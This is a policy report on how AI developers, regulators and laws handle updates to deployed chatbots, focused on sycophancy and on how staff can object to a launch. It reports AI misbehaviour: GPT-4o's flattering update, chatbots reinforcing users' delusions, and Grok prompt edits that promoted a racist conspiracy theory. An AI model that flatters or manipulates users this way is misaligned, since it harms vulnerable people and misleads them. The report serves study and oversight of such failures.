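The incidents allow a fairly concrete comparison of the engineering controls, since each of them has failed at least once in public.

| Control | Faults it is good at catching | A fault it missed |
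|---|---|---|
| Code review | Unauthorised edits, programming errors and plainly objectionable instructions | Several reviews missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning |
| Automated tests | Declines in something the company already measures | Weeks of testing missed the effect of the brevity line |
| Gradual rollout | Faults that appear only in real use, before they reach everyone | Anthropic's small first groups did not expose the bugs of August 2025 |
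| Public prompts | Instructions that outsiders would recognise as biased or improper | The public history lacked a line that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts |

Code review would have been the best protection against the May edit, because almost any independent reader would have objected to an instruction to push a political claim. Review works only if nobody, including executives, can bypass it. It is less effective when an instruction looks harmless but causes problems because of how a model interprets it, as with the lines about matching a post's tone.

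Automated tests are better at revealing such effects. Before the July update, xAI could have shown Grok a few hundred extremist posts and examined the replies. But someone has to think of the test first, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a narrow set of tests can create false confidence.

Gradual rollout limits how many people a fault reaches and lets staff compare the new version with the old. But it is slower, which would have been unwelcome when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery. It also depends on someone taking early complaints seriously, and these may look routine if only 0.8% of requests go wrong.

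Publishing prompts is the only one of the four controls that doesn't rely on the company to judge itself. It worked in February 2025, when users caught the instruction protecting Musk and Trump. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* started from xAI's decision in May to publish its prompts and argued that other developers should do the same. The researcher Renée DiResta suggested that xAI's move might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. xAI has since stopped updating the GitHub page, which fits part of her prediction, but nothing on the page shows why it stopped. She also wanted companies to disclose when they had manually adjusted a model's behaviour in response to news, regulators or executives. This would cover changes made through training, which published prompts can't show.

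A senior safety body could not replace these controls. A committee of executives would have been no more likely than Anthropic's engineers to find the deletion bug, and it could not have stopped an employee who was already evading review. Such a body would be more useful for deciding whether the company should want a change that works as intended. Anthropic's lower effort setting was one such change, although a product manager who consulted users might have handled that decision just as well.

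Making the test case's warmer update through the system prompt would be another such decision, and the change could pass all four engineering controls. A code reviewer would see a few friendly sentences. Tests of coding and reasoning would probably show no decline, and the first users might like the new tone, as they did with GPT-4o. If the company published the prompt, outsiders could read the sentences but would have to guess how strongly they would affect the model.

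A safety body could close that gap without reading every edit. It could choose which behaviours the company tests after each prompt change, set a limit on how much worse results may get, and review only the edits that exceed it. Anthropic already has a standard method for measuring sycophancy and has promised to test every prompt change to Claude Code. It would need to extend that promise to its chat apps and add sycophancy to the tests.

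## What laws and regulators ask when an existing model is changed

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules for modified AI models, but none requires a senior committee to approve a change to a chatbot's personality. The three states require developers to publish a report when they "substantially" modify a model, but largely let developers decide what that means. The EU comes closest to requiring a review before release, because its code of practice calls for developers to repeat their risk assessment if an update undermines it.

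Two groups of US officials have looked more directly at how chatbots treat people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has asked companies how they test their chatbots. A coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, has asked companies to test for sycophancy before release.

| Rule or demand | Status | Trigger | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
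| California's SB 53 | Binding law | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one | Publishing a transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Almost the same as California's | Publishing a transparency report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding law with staggered start dates | Almost the same as California's | Publishing a transparency report, plus yearly independent audits |
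| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | An update that materially undermines the developer's case for accepting a model's risks | Repeating the risk assessment and updating a report to the regulator before release |
| FTC order | Compulsory questions to seven companies | A first version, or a materially different or improved one | Describing past assessments and who approved each version |
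| Attorneys general's letter | Request | New models, "rollouts" and product releases | Testing for sycophancy, publishing the results and naming responsible executives |

### "Substantially modified" models in three states

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), signed into law on 29 September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines "deploy" and "model weight" but not "substantially modified". Instead, any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it decides when a change is big enough to report, so each of these companies sets its own threshold.

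A trigger a company writes for itself still has some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can loosen the trigger later, but it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Outsiders could then compare the trigger with the company's release log, although only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

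SB 53 sets no figure for how much improvement is substantial, so the warmer update from the test case could count as substantial or not. The law does define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, but that figure determines whether the law covers a model and doesn't help classify an update. A company that reads SB 53 as a law about catastrophes would probably count only a significant rise in dangerous capability as substantial, which would exclude the warmer update.

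Whether OpenAI's May 2026 style update was a substantial change depends on the definition. The update also changed how ChatGPT handled sexual content, so someone studying the model's behaviour might well call it substantial, but someone assessing bioweapons risk would have no reason to.

A system prompt edit is even less likely to count, because it leaves the model unchanged. An older California rule does cover whole generative AI systems and services, and requires developers to post information about their training data before they release a substantial modification to one. But adding a few sentences to a prompt involves no new training data, so the company would have little to disclose.

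Even if a company reported the warmer update, the report might not mention its tone. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, and they can put all of this in a system card. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping human control. Flattery harms people one conversation at a time, so it would rarely meet this definition.

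SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish information, but it also touches on internal review. A large developer must describe its governance practices and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not specify a committee, an officer or a veto. If a company's framework promised that a particular body would review every update, skipping that review could be a violation, which gives a cautious company a legal reason to promise less.

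New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amended act has the same trigger as SB 53 and also requires developers to explain when a modification is big enough to disclose.

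New York has a way to settle the question that California left to companies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the act and can adopt regulations. The office could presumably define "substantially modified", perhaps with examples of updates that do and don't count. A definition that covered behaviour as well as capability would make far more routine updates reportable, though the reports would still be about catastrophic risk.

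Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. They also left "substantial" undefined, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The main difference is that large developers will need an independent audit every year, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. An auditor with access to a company's records might notice an important update that the company had failed to report.

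According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, Illinois's requirement for a disclosure statement identifying the developer and its owners begins on 1 January 2027, and its requirement for a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028. Carahsoft says the transparency report is due before or at each deployment of a new or substantially modified model.

### When the EU code requires a new assessment

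The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. A company can choose another suitable method, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and signing the code doesn't prove that it has complied with the act.

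A company that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it releases a model. In the report, the company justifies its conclusion that the model's "systemic risks" are acceptable and describes how it decided to go ahead. Systemic risks are those that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU's market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society.

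The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. One example in the code is a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", for instance through further post-training. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and an affordance is roughly something a model's setting lets it do, such as using a tool. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates only if their capabilities jump unexpectedly, but under the EU code a change in behaviour can be enough to require an updated report.

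The warmer update changes a propensity. It is harder to tell whether it undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risk. If those reasons are test results on pathogens and hacking, a friendlier tone doesn't affect them. But if the company had argued that its model doesn't manipulate people or encourage dangerous beliefs, a version that agreed with users more readily could weaken that argument.

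If a company deliberately changes a model and the update does undermine the justification, the code requires the company to finish both a full risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available. Of all these rules, this is the closest to a mandatory safety review of an update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the code as requiring the risk process before a "significant update" to an existing model.

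The phrase "reasonable grounds" may also allow non-numerical evidence. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and it lets companies express their risk estimates in words. The two testers who thought the warmer version felt wrong could therefore supply relevant evidence. They would still have to connect their unease to a systemic risk, and "too eager to please" does little to establish that connection.

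The code deals with system prompts less directly. A company must include the system prompt in its Model Report, so any later edit makes the report slightly out of date. The Commission's examples of material changes are further post-training, access to more tools and more computing power when a model answers. These are only examples, so a prompt edit that drastically changed a model's propensities could also count. The edits that made Grok promote a racist conspiracy theory would be much more likely to count than adding a few friendly sentences.

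Most prompt edits don't require a full assessment, which is sensible because an assessment would delay urgent repairs such as OpenAI's Sunday-night fix. But the company decides which edits are material, and the AI Office may not see the new prompt until the next report.

The six-month report updates in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the exceptions to them, also come from the code. The warmer update might qualify for the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, because the code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

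Between full assessments, companies also run lighter tests. They choose what triggers these tests, which could be elapsed time, training computation or a stage of development, and they must justify the choice in their safety framework. A company could test a model after every round of post-training, as Google DeepMind does for dangerous capabilities, but the code doesn't require this.

### Flattery as a systemic risk

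Every company that follows the code must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Commission describes manipulation in much the same words as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but specifies that the manipulation targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Commission singles out persuasion over several turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

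Part of this description fits a sycophantic chatbot well, since flattery can build up over many turns without the user recognising it as a fault. But the description raises the same doubt as OpenAI's and Google's definitions, because accidental flattery is not part of anyone's strategy. The code's main concerns here, threats to democracy and fundamental rights, also have little to do with flattery.

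Public mental health may be a better route. Companies have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the code lists risks to public mental health among the examples they should draw on. It also treats a model's number of users as a possible source of risk. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that made a small proportion of them delusional could seriously affect public health.

Sycophancy may not count as a systemic risk under the code, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. A company could argue that it doesn't qualify, since smaller and older models can flatter people too. Others could argue that it does, since only a very capable model keeps someone's trust through weeks of conversation. The code doesn't resolve this, and companies are the first to decide which additional risks qualify.

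If a company did identify sycophancy as a systemic risk, it would have to define in advance what level of risk was acceptable, and it could release an update only if the risk stayed within that level. None of the developers has published such a limit for sycophancy.

### Senior bodies and incident reports in the EU

The code is more specific about senior responsibility than the state laws are. A company must assign someone to each of four tasks: overseeing its handling of systemic risk, managing the risk, monitoring how well this works, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Commission will presume an arrangement is good enough if a board committee or an independent body such as a council oversees the process, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create, and another executive, who runs neither, monitors them.

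That separation would keep risk monitoring apart from the pressure to release. But the committee oversees "processes and measures" and does not necessarily approve each update. An updated Model Report needs only the approvals set out in the company's own procedures. So if an update required no new report, the code would not require anyone senior to review it.

The code becomes much more relevant to chatbot behaviour once someone is harmed. A company must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days, even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model was a cause. A serious incident is also a listed ground for updating a Model Report.

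A hospitalisation linked to a flattering chatbot could therefore lead to the full assessment that the update avoided before release. That could stop the company from treating the flattery as only a matter of tone. The rule would have mattered in cases like the mental health crises that The New York Times reported among ChatGPT users, if they had occurred in the EU while the duties were in force.

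The Commission gained the power to enforce the act's duties on these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Since then, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. By mid-November 2026, it had held these powers for about three and a half months.

### The FTC's questions about updates

SB 53 focuses mainly on how companies develop frontier models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. California dealt with companion chatbots in a separate bill, SB 243. The FTC began looking at these chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they build, test and monitor them. The seven were Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap and Character Technologies, and did not include Anthropic.

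The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains an unusually direct version of the question of who reviews an update. Each company had to describe the assessments it made before launching a product and before deploying "any updated version with materially different or improved features, capabilities, accuracy, or reliability". For each assessment, it had to give:

- the version and the date it was deployed
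- the negative effects that staff looked for and found
- the main metrics and thresholds they used
- the protections they considered, and their reasons for rejecting any
- the job titles and expertise of the people who approved the version's deployment

The FTC did not list tone or personality among the changes that count. But many personality updates would count, because companies tend to improve several things at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A purely cosmetic change might not count, though a company would struggle to argue that constant flattery had no effect on accuracy.

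The FTC also asked questions that don't depend on whether an update is material: how each product uses system prompts, what companies do to make people chat more often or for longer, and how they monitor harmful effects after release. The order covers the period since 1 January 2022, which includes OpenAI's release of its sycophantic update. If the FTC's definition of a companion product covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's answer should identify the job of whoever approved that update.

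The public may never see the companies' answers, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The companies had 45 days to reply, and an official at each had to swear to the answers. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* explains that the orders let the agency carry out a broad study without pursuing a specific enforcement case. A company that had never assessed its updates would have to say so, but the order would not require it to start assessing them.

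### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December, a coalition of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They described several deaths and other tragedies in which reports had implicated chatbots, and cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure as evidence of the danger.

Several of the letter's 16 recommendations deal with the weaknesses in the GPT-4o launch. The attorneys general asked companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before offering them to the public, and to commit publicly to releasing the results "before rollouts". They wanted companies to keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to increase revenue. They also asked each company to make named executives responsible for sycophancy, model outputs and product releases, and to tie safety to those executives'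 performance assessments.

The request for named executives goes further than the three state laws. It would establish who is responsible for a chatbot's manner after an update, though it would not create a review committee. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave that responsibility unclear.

The attorneys general did not define "rollouts" or "product releases", though both phrases could easily cover an update to an existing chatbot. Their request about changes after release is narrower. They asked companies that detect sycophantic or delusional outputs to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. The list omits system prompts, even though OpenAI's first repair in April 2025 was a prompt edit.

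In their letter, the attorneys general ask companies to take 16 steps, which no statute requires as a package. The Connecticut Attorney General announced that the coalition was "demanding" stronger action, but the letter ends by respectfully urging companies to treat the problem seriously. The attorneys general also warn that companies without adequate safeguards might already be violating state laws on defective products, unfair practices, consumer warnings and children's privacy.

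Those older laws may matter more for routine updates than the new frontier AI laws because they have no threshold for a "substantial" modification and no list of catastrophic risks. If a chatbot misleads or endangers customers, it makes little difference whether the cause was a flagship launch, post-training or a sentence in the prompt. The attorneys general also argued that a company must keep monitoring its chatbot after release and correct harmful behaviour. However, these laws generally apply after someone has been harmed or misled, and they don't specify which committee should review an update before release.

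The attorneys general asked each company to confirm its commitment by 16 January 2026. Replies were to go by email to four of their staff, with proposed dates for a meeting, so the answers did not have to be public. The companies' publications since then suggest that they have adopted the recommendations only partly. OpenAI published safety results with its August 2026 update, much as the letter had asked, but did not include results on sycophancy.

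The attorneys general's June 2026 subpoena put more pressure on OpenAI, because a subpoena is harder to refuse than a letter. It is a way to collect evidence, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. If it leads to a consumer protection case, the states could ask a court to judge OpenAI's decision to release an update that made its chatbot flatter users, and they wouldn't first have to show that the update was a new frontier model.

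## Where a tester can object to an ordinary update

Suppose one of the two testers who dislike the warmer update objects that it praises people too readily, even though it has passed every test and users in the A/B test prefer it. OpenAI's and Google's written policies are broad enough for her to raise this concern without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Anthropic's published channel is narrower. None of the three has published a rule that would delay the launch while someone considers her objection.

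### The people preparing the launch

A tester's quickest option is to tell the product team, whose members either set the launch date or work with whoever does. They could get the update postponed without invoking any policy, but they also want to release it, and they have the favourable A/B results. At OpenAI, she could remind them that the company promised in May 2025 to let qualitative signals block a launch. She might still not know whom to convince, because OpenAI hasn't made clear who approves a model's behaviour.

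The staff who shape the model's behaviour would probably understand her complaint better. They could look for prompts that bring out the flattery and turn her impression into a set of examples she could use in every later channel. But they may not be able to stop the launch. OpenAI's behaviour team objected to the April 2025 update, and the company released it anyway.

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that ordinary discussions, including those about launches, are often the best place for AI safety concerns, because resolving them can take a lot of context. This is reasonable, since a compliance officer who has never used the new version would struggle to judge its tone. OpenAI also expects managers to pass concerns on promptly and to support people who speak up while unsure.

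### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

If a tester's colleagues dismiss her objection, she can take it to OpenAI's Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line. OpenAI introduced this hotline in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

A tester's complaint about the new version's tone would fit OpenAI's policy fairly easily. OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. Its examples include misleading outputs that could cause harm and gaps in the launch process. The tester needs a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, but she doesn't need a failed test. She could strengthen her complaint by connecting the tone to some harm, for instance by showing that the new version encourages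 people who describe a reckless medical plan.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" are making the decision with sufficient information. It may conclude that they are, or it may escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not specify who must refer ambiguous updates to the advisory group. A single employee can now start a referral, although Compliance decides whether it goes further.

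The April 2025 update might well have passed this kind of review. Compliance could have found that the decision makers knew about the testers' doubts, even though the decision was bad. The policy is therefore more useful to a tester whose objection never reached the decision makers than to one they overruled. OpenAI is fairly open about this and tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

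The review could also come too late. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives a status update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns and does not provide for postponing a launch during the review.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, assessed the policy two weeks after its publication. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy that any frontier AI company has made public, but reports no appeal process and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. There may be a route that the policy doesn't describe. In the survey *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety,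 that staff could report to a board member or board committee.

### Anthropic's channel for policy violations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a way to report possible violations of that policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one board member receives it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any violation it confirms. The board hears about all such reports every quarter, including unfounded ones.

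These promises are firmer than the ones OpenAI makes about AI safety concerns, but they cover a narrower subject. AIWI stresses that Anthropic's separate noncompliance policy, which describes the channel in more detail, is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published when AIWI wrote.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised noncompliance policy that also lets employees make informal inquiries about potential violations. This makes it easier for an employee who is unsure to come forward, since she can ask a question without alleging anything. The question still has to concern the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a concern that Claude now sounds too eager to please would not qualify by itself.

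She could get closer by asking about the tests. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the risk mitigations described in its Risk Reports, or to report noteworthy departures. All staff with regular clearance can read a lightly redacted version of each report. If the latest one relied on checks for manipulative behaviour that nobody had repeated on the warmer version, she could ask whether skipping them was a departure. That is a question about compliance, and it might prompt somebody to run the sycophancy tests. But if the answer was that Anthropic had followed its policy, she could not take her objection further through this channel.

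Anthropic may have a better internal route. It told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific policy was broken. The whistleblowing policy was not public at the time, so outsiders could not check how Anthropic would handle a concern about tone.

### Google's code and helpline

Google's wording is the most welcoming to vague doubts. In its Code of Conduct, Google tells staff to let someone in the company know "any time you feel our users aren't being well-served", so a feeling is enough and the harm need not be severe. However, this part of the code doesn't name anyone who must listen or reply.

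The formal channels deal more with misconduct. Staff can take a question or concern to their manager, human resources or the ethics team, and can report a suspected violation of the code or another policy to a helpline. Alphabet, Google's parent company, introduces that helpline with a warning about "unethical, illegal or irresponsible acts". Staff can also write to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, but the code offers this for concerns about misconduct by the chief executive and other very senior managers, which would hardly include approving a slightly ingratiating version of Gemini.

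According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. In the institute's survey, the company said its internal policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If it misses these deadlines, the person who made the report can escalate the matter inside the company or to a regulator. OpenAI and xAI reported no deadlines, and xAI's policy covered only violations of the law.

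Even Google DeepMind's deadlines are long for a chatbot update. A developer that releases a new version every 60 days could replace the warmer one a month before the tester gets her final answer.

### What SB 53 protects

A tester in California might next consider going to the state's Attorney General. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

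The California Legislature gave these protections to "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so someone who judges a chatbot's tone probably doesn't qualify.

Sycophancy almost certainly falls outside the law's definition of danger, too. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that danger must result from a catastrophic risk. A chatbot that reinforces users' delusions could pose a specific and substantial danger, but it would rarely count as a catastrophic risk, because the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident. If the warmer chatbot persuaded 60 people to stop taking essential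 medicine, for example, it would have harmed them in 60 separate conversations.

The law also protects covered employees who report violations of its transparency rules. If the developer's published framework promised to assess every retrained model for catastrophic risk, and the tester discovered that it had skipped the warmer one, she could report the broken promise even though her original complaint was about flattery. Staff who aren't covered employees can report such violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

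Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with anyone the report accuses. AIWI noted that OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous line to covered employees, but that its policy doesn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates or quarterly reports.

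Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited SB 53 with recognising that staff need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. These provisions make it safer to speak up, and if the company retaliates, a court can order temporary relief and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. But the law contains no procedure for postponing a launch while someone investigates a report.

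### Wrongdoing and doubt

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, criticised the limits of whistleblower law in a public letter. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes their argument that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its board safety committee.

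OpenAI has since moved towards what they wanted by accepting concerns about behaviour that breaks no rule. But whistleblower protection was never designed to provide what the tester of the warmer update needs. She isn't accusing anyone, and she may have no reason to fear for her job. She wants the person who approves the launch to consider her doubt first and, ideally, to explain why it isn't a reason to wait.

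A company could give testers the right to object without giving them a veto. It could require whoever approves an update to read any unresolved objections and answer them in writing before the release. This would take little effort for most updates, and it would leave a record, so the company could later count how often its testers had been right. A busy manager could satisfy the rule with one dismissive sentence, but that would still be an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI and its employees had different accounts of what the testers had said.

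### Users, outside testers and the press

After the launch, people outside the company can object too. Their objections often get results faster than a formal complaint procedure does, at least when the fault is obvious.

| Channel | How long it took, or how long the company allows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Compliance team | No published deadline for AI safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind's whistleblowing process | Up to 90 days for a final outcome |
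| Anthropic's noncompliance channel | A "prompt" investigation, with quarterly updates to the board |
| Public complaints about GPT-4o, April 2025 | About three days from the start of the release to a prompt edit, and five to a full rollback |
| User complaints about Claude, 2025 | About six weeks from the first fault to the end of the incident |
| State attorneys general's letter on sycophancy | More than seven months after the GPT-4o update, with no power to compel a change |

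A company can collect user ratings even sooner, during an A/B test. But ratings may mislead when the concern is flattery. Users already like the warmer update, so more ratings would probably weaken the tester's case.

Public complaints about GPT-4o worked because its flattery was funny and easy to screenshot. The complaints about Claude were easier to mistake for the usual grumbling. A slightly too warm chatbot might never produce a surge of complaints. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that someone who notices a problem with Claude can email the company's user safety team, but the address is mainly useful for specific safety issues and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions).

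Unlike users, outside testers can object before a launch if the company invites them to test, which it may not do for a routine update. They may also be able to use some internal channels. OpenAI's policy covers anyone who provides services to the company, and AIWI thinks Anthropic's noncompliance channel is open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

The tester could also talk to a journalist, but this is slow and risky. The New York Times published its reconstruction of the GPT-4o launch months after the rollback. OpenAI forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and examples from an unreleased model might well count as trade secrets. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI warns that the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Anthropic promises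 not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns, but this doesn't settle whether they can disclose confidential information.

A safer option is Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell the tester whether her worry was plausible and how to test it, but only the company could act on the answer.

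### How objections have fared

Much of the public evidence from staff is about larger disputes than a change in a chatbot's tone. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes safety-driven resignations at OpenAI and public arguments over agreements that could have cost departing staff their equity. It found no publicly reported case of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between its summer review and November 2025. It also describes repeated conflicts at Google between managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

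A later case involved an ordinary product decision. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. Landymore, in Futurism, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public facts don't establish a link between her objection and her dismissal, but colleagues who suspect one may be less willing to speak up.

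A former Google DeepMind employee who tried to stop a military contract and then resigned wrote in Transformer that the final deal with the Pentagon contained "zero binding concessions" to the staff who had objected. Managers might give way more easily over an update that makes a chatbot friendlier, since it involves less money and politics.

AIWI warns that people who report internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people probably raise a problem inside the company first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if retaliation were rare. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy, which would make them less likely to rely on it. AIWI campaigns for better policies, so it has an interest in this finding.

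The April 2025 testers remain the best-documented example of people objecting to a chatbot's tone. Nothing public indicates that any of them used the Integrity Line, which OpenAI had opened a year earlier. They may not have thought of it, since few people would report a chatbot to a compliance hotline for seeming too nice.
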